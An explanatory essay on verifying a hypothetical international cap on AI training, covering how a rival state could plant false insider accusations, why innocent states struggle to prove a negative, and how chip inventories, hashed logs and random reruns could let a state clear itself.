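# Why false claims of covert AI training are cheap to make and hard to refute

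## What an AI treaty would forbid and how an insider's accusation would enter it

Proposals for an AI treaty would have states agree to stop or cap the training of the most powerful models. Each party would want to know that the others were complying. Cameras and meters in data centres could provide some of that information, and insiders could provide more. An engineer, a building contractor or an official might tell a foreign government or an international body that their own side is cheating.

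Such testimony can be false. A rival government could invent an insider, or coach a real one, to accuse a state that has kept every rule. It is unclear how easily a rival could do this, or how well the accused state could clear itself. No limit on AI training appears to be in force between states as of December 2026, so nobody has yet made or answered such an accusation under one. Any judgement has to rely on indirect evidence from draft treaty texts, what computing hardware can reveal, and the history of nuclear, chemical and biological agreements.

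### Training runs and compute

A modern AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. To train the model, computers run data through it, measure its errors and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce them, repeating this a vast number of times. The whole process is called a training run. Developers usually follow the main run with shorter ones, known as post-training, which teach the model to follow instructions or improve it at particular tasks. Using a finished model to answer a user's question is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

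All of this takes compute, meaning both the processing work and the chips that do it. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. They usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the number format most often used for comparison. Chips that together match the capacity of one H100 count as one H100-equivalent.

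### The limits in one draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an American non-profit whose staff argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025, members of its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes the full text of a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They describe their numbers as guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The draft is still a useful example because it covers both the ban and what would happen after somebody reports a violation.

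| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, for example on a model older than the treaty | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Party reports it beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents housed or networked together | Allowed only at a declared site, under monitoring |

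Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they limit training operations because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. A developer can estimate the FLOP total in advance, and a numerical limit avoids disputes over wording. As a precedent, they cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. By the estimate they use, the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall about threefold each year, so a fixed cap would permit stronger models every year. They therefore let the treaty's technical body adjust the thresholds and ban research into more efficient training.

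The limit on clusters exists because outsiders cannot see a run's FLOP total, but chips are physical, expensive and made by few firms. The work done in a run is roughly the number of chips, times their speed, times the hours they spend on it. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. At the same efficiency, 2,000 H100s would reach the banned total of 10^24 FLOP in just under six days, so a covert training run could finish before anyone thought to look for it.

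Breaching the limit would not take unusual skill either. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed ceiling, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. A false accusation would therefore describe something many companies had done openly a year or two earlier. The accused state could not defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose, because the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the dispute would be about whether the training run happened.

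Governments are nowhere near signing such a treaty. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". The four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, but none caps compute. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), ministers are putting the agreement ahead of a domestic law. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes this as a deal among AI labs, with safeguards due before each step up in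 capability.

### Insiders among the other ways of checking

An insider's word would be one of several sources of information for a verifier, meaning whoever judges compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and its partners, lists six approaches that a verifier could combine. Three rely on equipment. Security features built into AI chips log what the chips do, network taps intercept the data passing between chips, and analog sensors record quantities such as power use, which analysts can compare with the declared work. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the ordinary work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think that each approach, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, at least for the activity they study, the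 use of thousands of chips over several months. But they expect cheats to be able to get round the equipment until engineers improve it substantially, whereas whistleblower programmes are simple, have precedents and are nearly ready to use.

Because of that difference in readiness, a treaty signed soon would rely on human testimony, true or false, while the instruments that might confirm or contradict it were still immature. When Baker and colleagues compare the six, the drawback they list for whistleblowers is that their value depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. That drawback concerns guilty states that nobody reports, so the case of an innocent state that is falsely accused needs separate treatment.

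### The path of a report

Suppose a cooling contractor works in a country that belongs to the coalition but has no seat on its governing council. The contractor reports that a warehouse missing from the country's declarations held 2,000 H100s for a week in the spring.

Under Article X of the draft, the contractor could qualify for protection. The article covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information, along with relatives and close associates who help them or face danger because of them. The person must act "in good faith", and the information must be "credible". It can concern a planned or attempted violation as well as a completed one. There are many possible witnesses. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the main chip companies employ around a million people.

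The contractor could make the accusation in several ways. The coalition's technical body would run a confidential channel that accepted anonymous reports, and each state would run a domestic channel connected to it. The contractor could also go directly to any other party to the treaty, which in practice might mean a foreign intelligence service. Some genuine insiders would have good reason to prefer that. The technical body must protect a whistleblower's identity, but it must also give the United States and China, unfiltered, everything it receives that bears on compliance. An engineer reporting on an American or Chinese project might doubt that the body would follow both rules under pressure. If enough real whistleblowers went to foreign governments, a report that surfaced through a rival government would look normal.

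In return, states would have to protect the contractor from all retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution and imprisonment, and confidentiality contracts would not bind anyone who made a protected disclosure. Other parties to the treaty would offer asylum and safe travel to the contractor and their family. The drafters mention that states could also pay whistleblowers, but add that this might look like paying citizens to defect. They regard the protections as an advance on nuclear practice, since nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system shields informants from their own governments. As a precedent for asylum, they cite a 1949 American law that admitted up to a hundred defectors a year, with their families, where this served national security or the intelligence services. Under that law, the United States sheltered people whose information it wanted.

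A division of the technical body would then compare the contractor's account with whatever else states had sent in. The United States and China would each run their own assessment in parallel. The Executive Council, whose only initial members are those two countries, would make the final decision to ask for more information, drop the matter or order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

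A challenge inspection needs credible information and the agreement of every Council member. Once the Council had called one, the accused state would have 24 hours to open the warehouse. Meanwhile, officials from another party could watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to accept the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such visits a year unless the Council changed the limit. The contractor's country would have no vote, but the United States and China could each use theirs to block an inspection of their own territory. Blocking one might not help them much. Baker and colleagues observe that a treaty could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation practice already does.

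The accusing state could also raise the matter directly with the accused state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The drafters borrowed this procedure from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer. They shortened the period because AI work moves fast, but this also gives an innocent government less time to collect its records. If the Council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

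The most serious thing that could follow from an insider's accusation is action under Article XII, which lets any party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project take necessary and proportionate steps against it, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on the hardware. Except in emergencies, states are supposed to try measures such as sanctions before using force. The acting state must publish a statement identifying the activities it is targeting, and the Council reviews whether the action complies with the article. Scher and colleagues hope that their deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling, but Article XII does not require states to wait for an inspection. A government that called the case an emergency could publish the accusation and act on it at the same time. Governments can also brief a newspaper or address the UN Security Council without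 using any treaty procedure.

### Mistaken, malicious and planted reports

The same story about the warehouse could be untrue for quite different reasons.

The contractor might have been mistaken. The draft lets the technical body authorise large runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above the strict threshold, and someone who services the cooling system might not know about the exemption. The chips might have been doing inference, or might have been on their way to a declared site. An honest mistake meets the good-faith condition, and a verifier has good reason to welcome the report, because punishing mistakes would discourage people from reporting.

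A contractor in a dispute over unpaid bills, or a dismissed engineer, might also invent the chips to hurt a former client or employer. Such a report fails the good-faith test if anyone can discover the motive, which is harder to do when the channel is anonymous. However, the accuser generally has to work alone, with only the documents they took or can fake, and without a government to keep defending the story when its flaws begin to show.

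A planted report is an accusation that a rival state has invented or arranged, knowing it to be false. The person who delivers it may be an agent with a false career history, a real employee who has taken money, or a real employee who sincerely believes a forged memo that the state arranged for them to find. An employee deceived by the memo acts in good faith and would pass any interview about motives. The report would then only have to meet the "credible" condition, and an intelligence service could shape the story to meet it.

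After the report arrived, the sponsoring state could vouch for the source while refusing, on grounds of secrecy, to let others question them. It could also supply its own supporting intelligence, request an inspection and, if it sat on the Council, vote on that request. The accused state would have to show that it had not done what the report alleged. An empty warehouse would not prove this, because inspectors would find the same thing if someone had removed the chips before the inspection.

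## The case that accusing is cheaper than disproving

A rival can accuse a state of covert AI training with just a story and someone to tell it, while the accused state has to account for everything it might have done in secret. The case that accusing is easier than disproving rests on three premises: that training leaves little lasting physical residue, that the same data centres do permitted and forbidden work, and that no state can show that it has no undeclared project. If all three hold, an innocent state can admit every inspector who asks and still look nearly as suspicious as before.

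Most of the research supporting this case is about how a treaty could catch cheats or why states so rarely agree to limit weapons, not about planted reports. But the obstacles researchers found also make it hard for a state to clear itself of a false claim. There is no AI treaty to study, so their evidence comes from designs for AI treaties and from experience with older weapons.

### What chips and buildings reveal

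When a training run ends, the operator can put the same chips to other work at once, and the trained model is a file that staff can copy, move or delete. Uranium enrichment, by contrast, scatters particles that inspectors can swab from floors and pipes long afterwards. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report from July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes computation as universal and fungible. Any suitable chip can do a given calculation, and an hour on one chip can replace an hour on another, so an outsider without further information cannot tell which machines did what. Satellite images show the rough size of a data centre, and other sources may hint at the hardware inside, but neither shows what the chips computed.

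A company that trained no model in March has the same building and chips in April as a company that did. This helps a state that cheats, but it also leaves an innocent one with little evidence to offer. Electricity bills and network logs may survive, but their value depends on what someone chose to record at the time.

The presence of chips doesn't show whether covert training is happening, because a hall of 2,000 chips can be used to train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Like the draft treaty, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) targets large training runs as a stand-in for dangerous AI. This narrows the question, but inspectors still have to distinguish large training runs from other workloads. Harack and colleagues note that analysts find it very hard to classify workloads reliably, even with substantial data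 on how the hardware is running and even when nobody is hiding anything. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an operator can spread one run over several data centres with little loss of efficiency. A thousand ordinary-looking jobs could then be pieces of one forbidden run, so an accuser could claim that almost any busy data centre is taking part in one.

### The asymmetric burden of proof

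A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as it can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. It can't demonstrate that it lacks a capability, so a verifier may need a lot of evidence of different kinds before believing it. Harack and colleagues call this the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims". A government can describe what one research team does, but it can hardly show that no other team exists. It can publish its law against covert training and a list of prosecutions, but a sceptic can still suspect that officials are secretly working around the law.

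Testimony is lopsided in the same way. An accused government could let verifiers interview its engineers, and they could all deny the charge. But a guilty government could get the same denials by keeping the real witnesses away from the interviewers, staffing the project with loyal people, or threatening anyone who knew. For the same reason, the fact that no insider has come forward does little to clear a state. An insider's accusation carries more weight than a denial because a guilty government would have tried to prevent it, and a rival who plants a report benefits from that extra weight.

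Verifiers cope with the asymmetry in part by building their checks around declarations, which are limited in number and make concrete claims. If a party declares 40 sites, inspectors can visit each one and count the chips, but they have no address to visit to check its claim that it has no other sites. States also use satellites and intelligence agencies to find omissions and deter anyone from attempting them. Harack and colleagues add that computing power is finite, so the more of a country's known chips the verifier can account for, the fewer remain for a hidden project, although a secret chip factory would add chips missing from that count.

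Someone who plants a report can allege that there is a forty-first site, and perfect records from the 40 declared sites would not contradict it. The accused state has to establish that its declarations leave nothing out, which is itself a negative claim.

### How AI compares with nuclear, chemical and biological technology

All of these technologies are dual-use to some degree, yet states have managed to police some of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables.

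The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether engineers develop them along different paths, whether owners deploy them differently, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. When it is low, outsiders must watch more closely to detect a violation.

The second variable is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes close monitoring more dangerous for the state that allows it, since an inspector who comes to check one thing will see other things too. Where observers cannot tell military from civilian uses and integration is high, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which almost no agreement is workable. They tested this on 24 military technologies. AI is not among them, but they forecast in their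 conclusion that it will fall into the dead zone.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, since 1945 | Low | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical, since 1850 | Low | Low | High | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, since 1953 | Low | Low | High | Treaty with no verification system |
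| AI (forecast) | Low | High | High | Expected dead zone |

The nuclear case shows how inspection can help an innocent state. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so outsiders needed to see inside. Because nuclear facilities are separate from the rest of a country's armed forces and industry, inspecting them revealed little else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no wider security objection. They recognised that inspections would let Moscow confirm that Bonn was not secretly building a bomb, which made an attack on Germany less likely.

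If the forecast is right, an AI data centre accused of covert training would be in a much worse position. Low distinguishability would make the accusation plausible, because permitted activity looks like forbidden activity. High integration would make it hard to disprove, because the same chips might serve banks, hospitals and the army.

The forecast warrants caution. Chemical and biological technology receive identical scores in the table, but only chemical technology has inspectors, so the two variables cannot be the whole explanation. Vaynman and Volpe rate the biological case as only moderate support for their theory. The forecast also concerns military uses of AI, whereas inspectors enforcing a cap on training would have to decide whether a run was too large, not whether a model was military. That is probably an easier question, but the worry about integration remains because inspectors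 would be looking at the same chips.

### Why an innocent state might refuse inspection

A falsely accused state may still have reason to refuse inspectors full access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. Monitoring has to be good enough that the first state would expect to be caught if it cheated. But it must not reveal so much that the second state would do better to exploit the information, by attacking or by building up its own weapons, than to keep the agreement. So there is a minimum and a maximum level of access, and a deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

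Inspectors need more access to rule out a forbidden activity when it is small, takes little time or resembles permitted work. A country can accept less inspection when it keeps secrets in the same place. All of these conditions could apply to a covert training run. Inspectors who examined a cluster closely enough to rule out a forbidden run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do intelligence work.

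Coe and Vaynman apply the model to Iraq, which had no banned weapons programmes running by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the access to overthrow his regime, while senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. Governments may also refuse inspections to hide weakness. Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were. A government accused of a covert training run might likewise be hiding that half its chips do not work.

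The severity of the tradeoff depends partly on how negotiators design the inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The 1987 treaty kept intrusive inspections but limited where inspectors could go. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the details of the permitted ones. A falsely accused state would benefit greatly from an equivalent for AI chips, if anybody can build one.

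The model also leaves out false accusations, since its monitoring state can miss cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. A rival could raise that rate whenever it wanted by planting false reports.

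### How doubt can lead to more doubt

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), published by the national security site War on the Rocks, describes how limiting access can also create a feedback loop. A state that fears monitors will spy on it limits what they may see, which leaves uncertainty about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other state use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

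Better technology may not end this cycle, because AI tools that help analysts detect more cheating also let them infer more from harmless data. A series of bare compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage patterns might show how reliable a country's computing is. An adversary can also store today's data and analyse it with the tools available in five years. Daley concludes that a cautious state will judge every request for access by the worst that could result.

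The nuclear test ban is a historical parallel. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of a full ban also argued that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying.

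Daley is writing about a milder agreement than the draft by Scher and colleagues, one in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other without capping them. No one has yet observed the loop in AI. The argument is by analogy, and the 1963 talks also failed over inspection procedures and treaty wording. Still, it suggests that a rival's planted report would only need to create a doubt that people who already disliked the treaty could use. The accused state would then face demands for access that it had good reasons to refuse.

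### What a clean search is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a search can help an accused state. Suppose the verifier initially sees a 5% chance that the state is cheating. Suppose also that an insider report appears in 30% of cases of cheating and in 5% of cases of compliance, where it comes from error, spite or a rival's planning.

Among 10,000 parties like this one, 500 would be cheating, and insiders would report 150 of them. Insiders would also report 475 of the 9,500 that were complying. Only 150 of the 625 reports would be true, so one report raises the probability of cheating from 5% to 24%. The accused state is still probably innocent, but few governments would ignore a roughly one-in-four chance of a project they believed could be catastrophic.

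Suppose inspectors search all 625 accused parties and find nothing at most of them. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often the inspectors would find covert training where it existed.

| If the party were cheating, inspectors would find it | Guilty parties they would miss, out of 150 | Suspicion after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 15 | about 3% |
| 83% of the time | 25 | 5%, as before the report |
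| 30% of the time | 105 | about 18% |

With the thorough search, 475 innocent parties and only 15 guilty ones get a clean result, so suspicion of a party with a clean result falls below where it started. With the weak search, the same 475 innocent parties get a clean result, but so do 105 guilty ones, and most of the suspicion remains. A false accusation is hard to refute when a guilty state would probably have passed the search too, because a clean result then provides little information.

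All three premises affect the chance of detection in the left-hand column. Inspectors are less likely to find a covert run if training leaves few traces, if permitted work can disguise it, or if it took place at a site they do not know about. Fear of spying lowers the chance further, because the accused state restricts the search. Repeating a weak search helps only if each attempt could find what the others missed. If five independent searches, each with a 30% chance of success, found nothing, suspicion would return to about 5%. But five visits to the same declared sites would reveal no more about a hidden one than the first did.

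Refusing the search is worse. Suppose a guilty state would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one 30% of the time, to protect its secrets. A refusal would then raise suspicion from 24% to 49%. If the verifier wrongly believed that innocent states refuse only 5% of the time, suspicion would rise to 85%. Coe and Vaynman argue that American officials made this kind of error over Iraq.

### What the argument assumes

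The three premises support the claim that an accusation is hard to disprove, but they do not show that a convincing one is easy to make. That depends on how hard it is to train a false witness, forge documents and survive questioning, and on how specific the story has to be. If a report names a warehouse and a week, the accused state can check details such as the lease, the delivery records or the power supply. A report of a project somewhere in the country is harder to disprove, but a sensible verifier would give it less weight.

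The example also assumes that false reports are rare. If rivals planted them so often that 20% of complying parties faced one, a report would raise suspicion only from 5% to about 7%. Frequent use would therefore make the tactic less effective, but it would also make genuine insiders less credible. Under the example's original assumption, two independent reports would raise suspicion to 65%, but the verifier should count two reports from witnesses coached by the same rival as little more than one.

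A critic could also challenge each premise directly. On physical residue, Daley regards a large frontier training run as a fairly visible industrial event because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. That is a good answer for the largest runs, but a weaker one for a run just over the draft treaty's limit, which 2,000 chips could finish in under six days. A critic can add that states could agree to create residue, rather than rely on what happens to survive, by having chips or network equipment keep records that nobody can secretly alter. The premise would then apply to unmonitored computing but not to declared sites.

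On shared data centres, the critic can reply that technology does not determine how easily observers can tell uses apart. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space rockets did not, and the Americans stopped demanding inspections. Governments could likewise keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend, so that inspections reveal less. They also think random checks would catch a training run split into many small jobs. If inspectors examined one job in a hundred, they would almost certainly pick at least one from a run split into a thousand, though they would still have to recognise it. They also object that Vaynman and Volpe did not consider cryptographic methods, which might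 let a state prove what its chips had done without handing over the data.

Of the three claims, the one that nobody can prove a hidden project does not exist is the most open to challenge. Baker and colleagues break the problem into smaller questions by asking whether anyone is misusing declared clusters, whether known data centres contain undeclared ones, and whether undeclared clusters exist elsewhere. They think that a verifier who could answer all of these could also say what large-scale AI work a state had not done. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that inspectors with access to every place at all times could have cleared Iraq, and that the Iraq Survey Group did settle the matter at modest cost after the invasion. But that team worked in an occupied country whose government had no secrets left to protect, and few accused states would accept such a search.

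Verifiers have never had complete proof. When the missile treaty came before the Senate in 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz testified that no verification is ever 100 percent certain, and the United States ratified the treaty anyway. Daley accepts this for AI too ("We will not prove the negative") and would settle for detecting serious cheating early enough to respond. By that standard, the accused state has to show only that whatever might remain hidden is too small to matter, though under the draft treaty a cluster of 2,000 chips would already be too large.

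## The case that a state with good records can clear itself

Researchers who design verification systems tend to be more hopeful about the accused state. They accept that a government cannot directly show the absence of a covert training run, but they want it to account for what its chips did until too little computing is left over for a forbidden run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out this approach, which later designs build on, and describes it as proving that a run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did. Verification would then help honest states as well as catch cheats. Harack and colleagues say one of its main purposes is to let a compliant state keep demonstrating its compliance openly and officially.

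No government has yet cleared itself like this, so the case rests on designs, arithmetic and a few early tests.

### How much a count of chips can rule out

Since chip time is finite, the value of a state's accounts depends on how much of it they leave unexplained.

One H100 running at full speed would take about 11,600 days to reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A country with a million H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 30 days, enough for 2,600 runs at the ceiling. The table gives the largest run that could fit into whatever part of the month the country failed to explain.

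| Share of the month's computing accounted for | Largest run that fits in the rest |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 99% | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 99.9% | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 99.99% | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

To rule out a run at the ceiling, the country would have to account for more than 99.96% of its computing. Existing proposals for such records are much less exact. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the chip time, user, model and data for every job, so that outsiders can check how much computing goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would fail against companies with a strong motive to mislead, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. In the example country, a 6% error would leave room for a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Records with that much error could refute a charge of training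 a very large model but not a charge of slightly exceeding a low cap.

Chips made in secret would be missing from the count, but Harack and colleagues point out that the money and engineers a country puts into known chip factories are not available for secret ones, which allows a rough estimate of how many chips are missing.

The accounts are much more useful when the dispute concerns a single site. At a site with 20,000 H100s, a run at the ceiling would take almost 2% of a month's computing, compared with 0.04% for the whole country. An accused state would therefore do best to show in detail what the chips at the named site were doing.

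### What the state could produce for a declared site

Shavit proposes a chip inventory that starts at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind that efficient training needs. Governments could count chips as they left the plants and enter each serial number in a directory of owners, which would also record later sales and breakages. If a chip went missing on the way, its last holder would have to explain. An accused state could then show inspectors the directory's list for the site, and they could pick chips from it at random, check the serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. A state that did not want foreigners in its data centre could remove the storage and send the chosen chips to a neutral place.

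During a large training run, the model's parameters are spread across many chips, each of which holds an up-to-date piece. Shavit proposes that each chip's built-in software pause at random moments, save a snapshot of its piece to the owner's storage and log a hash, a short string calculated from the snapshot. Any change to the snapshot changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the snapshot. Two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same piece, so the hash is a fingerprint of whatever the chip was training at that moment.

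Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Shavit's calculation assumes that each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days and that the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a run within a month of its end. Under those assumptions, an owner of 100,000 H100s would face about 3,000 chip inspections a year with the limit set at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or around 770 with the limit at 10^25. A world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 232 inspectors at the higher limit, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The draft treaty's lower ceiling would require roughly ten times as many people, because the number of inspections rises as the limit falls. The calculation also covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

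A fingerprint is of little use until the owner explains what produced it, so for each snapshot the owner would supply a transcript of the training run. The transcript would contain the data in the order the chips processed it, the settings, the starting point, and full copies of the model saved along the way. The verifier would choose pairs of neighbouring copies, load the earlier one, repeat the training steps between them, and check that the result came close enough to the later one. The check could not require an exact match, because small hardware differences make repeated training drift. Once a transcript had passed, the verifier could use it to work out the run's total FLOP.

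Shavit adapted this method from one that computer scientists devised in 2021 to establish who had trained a model. Shavit's version would require honest states to keep a lot of records. One piece of a model does not reveal how long its training lasted, so owners would have to keep transcripts for small runs as well as large ones.

Shavit's snapshots require special software on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to log a data centre's traffic without changing the chips. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world hashes all the traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the data. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the matching data, which goes to a secure facility where computers check that the declared work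 turns those inputs into those outputs.

A device that monitors traffic leaving the building targets the product of a covert run, because a trained model is useful to its makers mainly if they can get it, or its answers, out. If the owner can trace all outgoing traffic to declared work, no forbidden model left by a monitored cable. The device does not prevent a run inside the building, and it depends on guards and sensors to ensure there is no other link.

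*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that combines such logs with reruns. This working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff also wrote the draft treaty. The owner would keep a running list of which hashes belong to which job. When the verifier chose some of them, the owner would deliver the data to an isolated room inside its data centre. There, at least three sets of computers, supplied by the owner, the verifier and a third party, would each check the data against the hashes and repeat the work, then compare verdicts. The room would release a result only if all the sets agreed.

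### The arithmetic of random checks

A verifier needs to rerun only a small random sample of a site's work, provided that the state finalized its records before learning which parts the verifier would choose. Rerunning all of the work would take another site just as large.

Suppose the records divide a month's work into segments of equal size, and 1% of the segments are false because the chips were doing something else. If the verifier picks 300 segments at random, the chance that all of them are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment.

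| False share of the declared work | Chance that 300 reruns catch it | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

The number of reruns needed hardly depends on the total number of segments, so the method suits large sites. At the site with 20,000 H100s, 1% of a month's work is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or half the draft treaty's ceiling. If each segment were ten hours of work for one chip, 300 reruns would take 3,000 chip-hours, compared with the 14.4 million its chips worked that month. An accusation against the whole million-chip country would be harder to answer, because a run at the ceiling would be such a small share of its work that the verifier would need about 7,800 reruns for the same confidence.

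The calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If it did so only 80% of the time, the chance of detection with 300 reruns would fall only from 95% to 91%. A false record that passed every rerun would be more worrying, and Shavit considers this problem unsolved. Researchers later found ways to fool the original 2021 method, and nobody had a provably secure replacement when Shavit wrote. The verifier does have one advantage, because the state must commit to its records without knowing which tests it will face.

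### How a denial becomes evidence

Passing 300 random reruns is stronger evidence of innocence than a denial, because an innocent state would nearly always pass, while a state that had falsified 1% of its records would pass only about one time in twenty.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, 150 of the 625 accused parties were guilty. If each had to pass 300 reruns, all 475 innocent parties would pass, along with about seven guilty ones. The probability that a party that passed was guilty would be about 1.5%, well below the 5% before anyone accused it. But this assumes that guilty parties cheat at declared sites. If half of them used hidden sites instead, the probability of guilt after a pass would still be about 14%.

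It also assumes that innocent parties always pass, but equipment is not that reliable. If faults made one honest segment in a thousand fail to reproduce, an innocent state would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of its 300 reruns. At one in ten thousand, the chance would be about 3%. Cankaya observes that a mismatch alone does not show whether the cause was malice or a malfunction, and warns that an agreement would collapse if verifiers treated every bug as a violation. The working paper recommends testing the system beforehand to measure its false alarm rate, and agreeing on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of error or guilt, but it leaves the details to negotiators. This is a serious gap for a falsely accused state, because a rival that had planted a report would have a strong incentive to present a glitch as confirmation.

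Better software would narrow the gap. Cankaya and colleagues cite 2025 research showing that a model run twice under identical conditions can give exactly the same output. They also cite software released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2026 that achieves this in a leading model with little apparent loss of speed.

### Records have to exist before the accusation

This defense depends on hashes that someone else received at the time. If the verifier received a hash of the state's records in March, the state cannot alter those records undetected after an accusation in June. Files that the state assembles in June are much weaker evidence, because a guilty state could assemble them too. A state whose recording equipment arrived in May would have no comparable evidence about March.

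The state must also keep the underlying data for as long as anyone might ask for it, including saved copies of models that can each take up terabytes. Under Cankaya's rules, a party that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails outright, so an honest government that lost its archive in a fire would look the same as one that had deleted it.

If an innocent state recorded its activity early and the verifier already holds hashes of the files, the state could probably also retrieve them within the draft treaty's five-day deadline for an answer. Auditors can go back to old records with better software, so a state that has kept them can answer a suspicion raised again years later.

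### Disclosing records without giving up secrets

A state with good records may still be unwilling to show them, because they contain its models, its training methods and its customers' data. Shavit proposed giving the verifier only hashes of the transcripts at first. The files themselves would later go into a cluster that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection, and only the result of the check would leave it.

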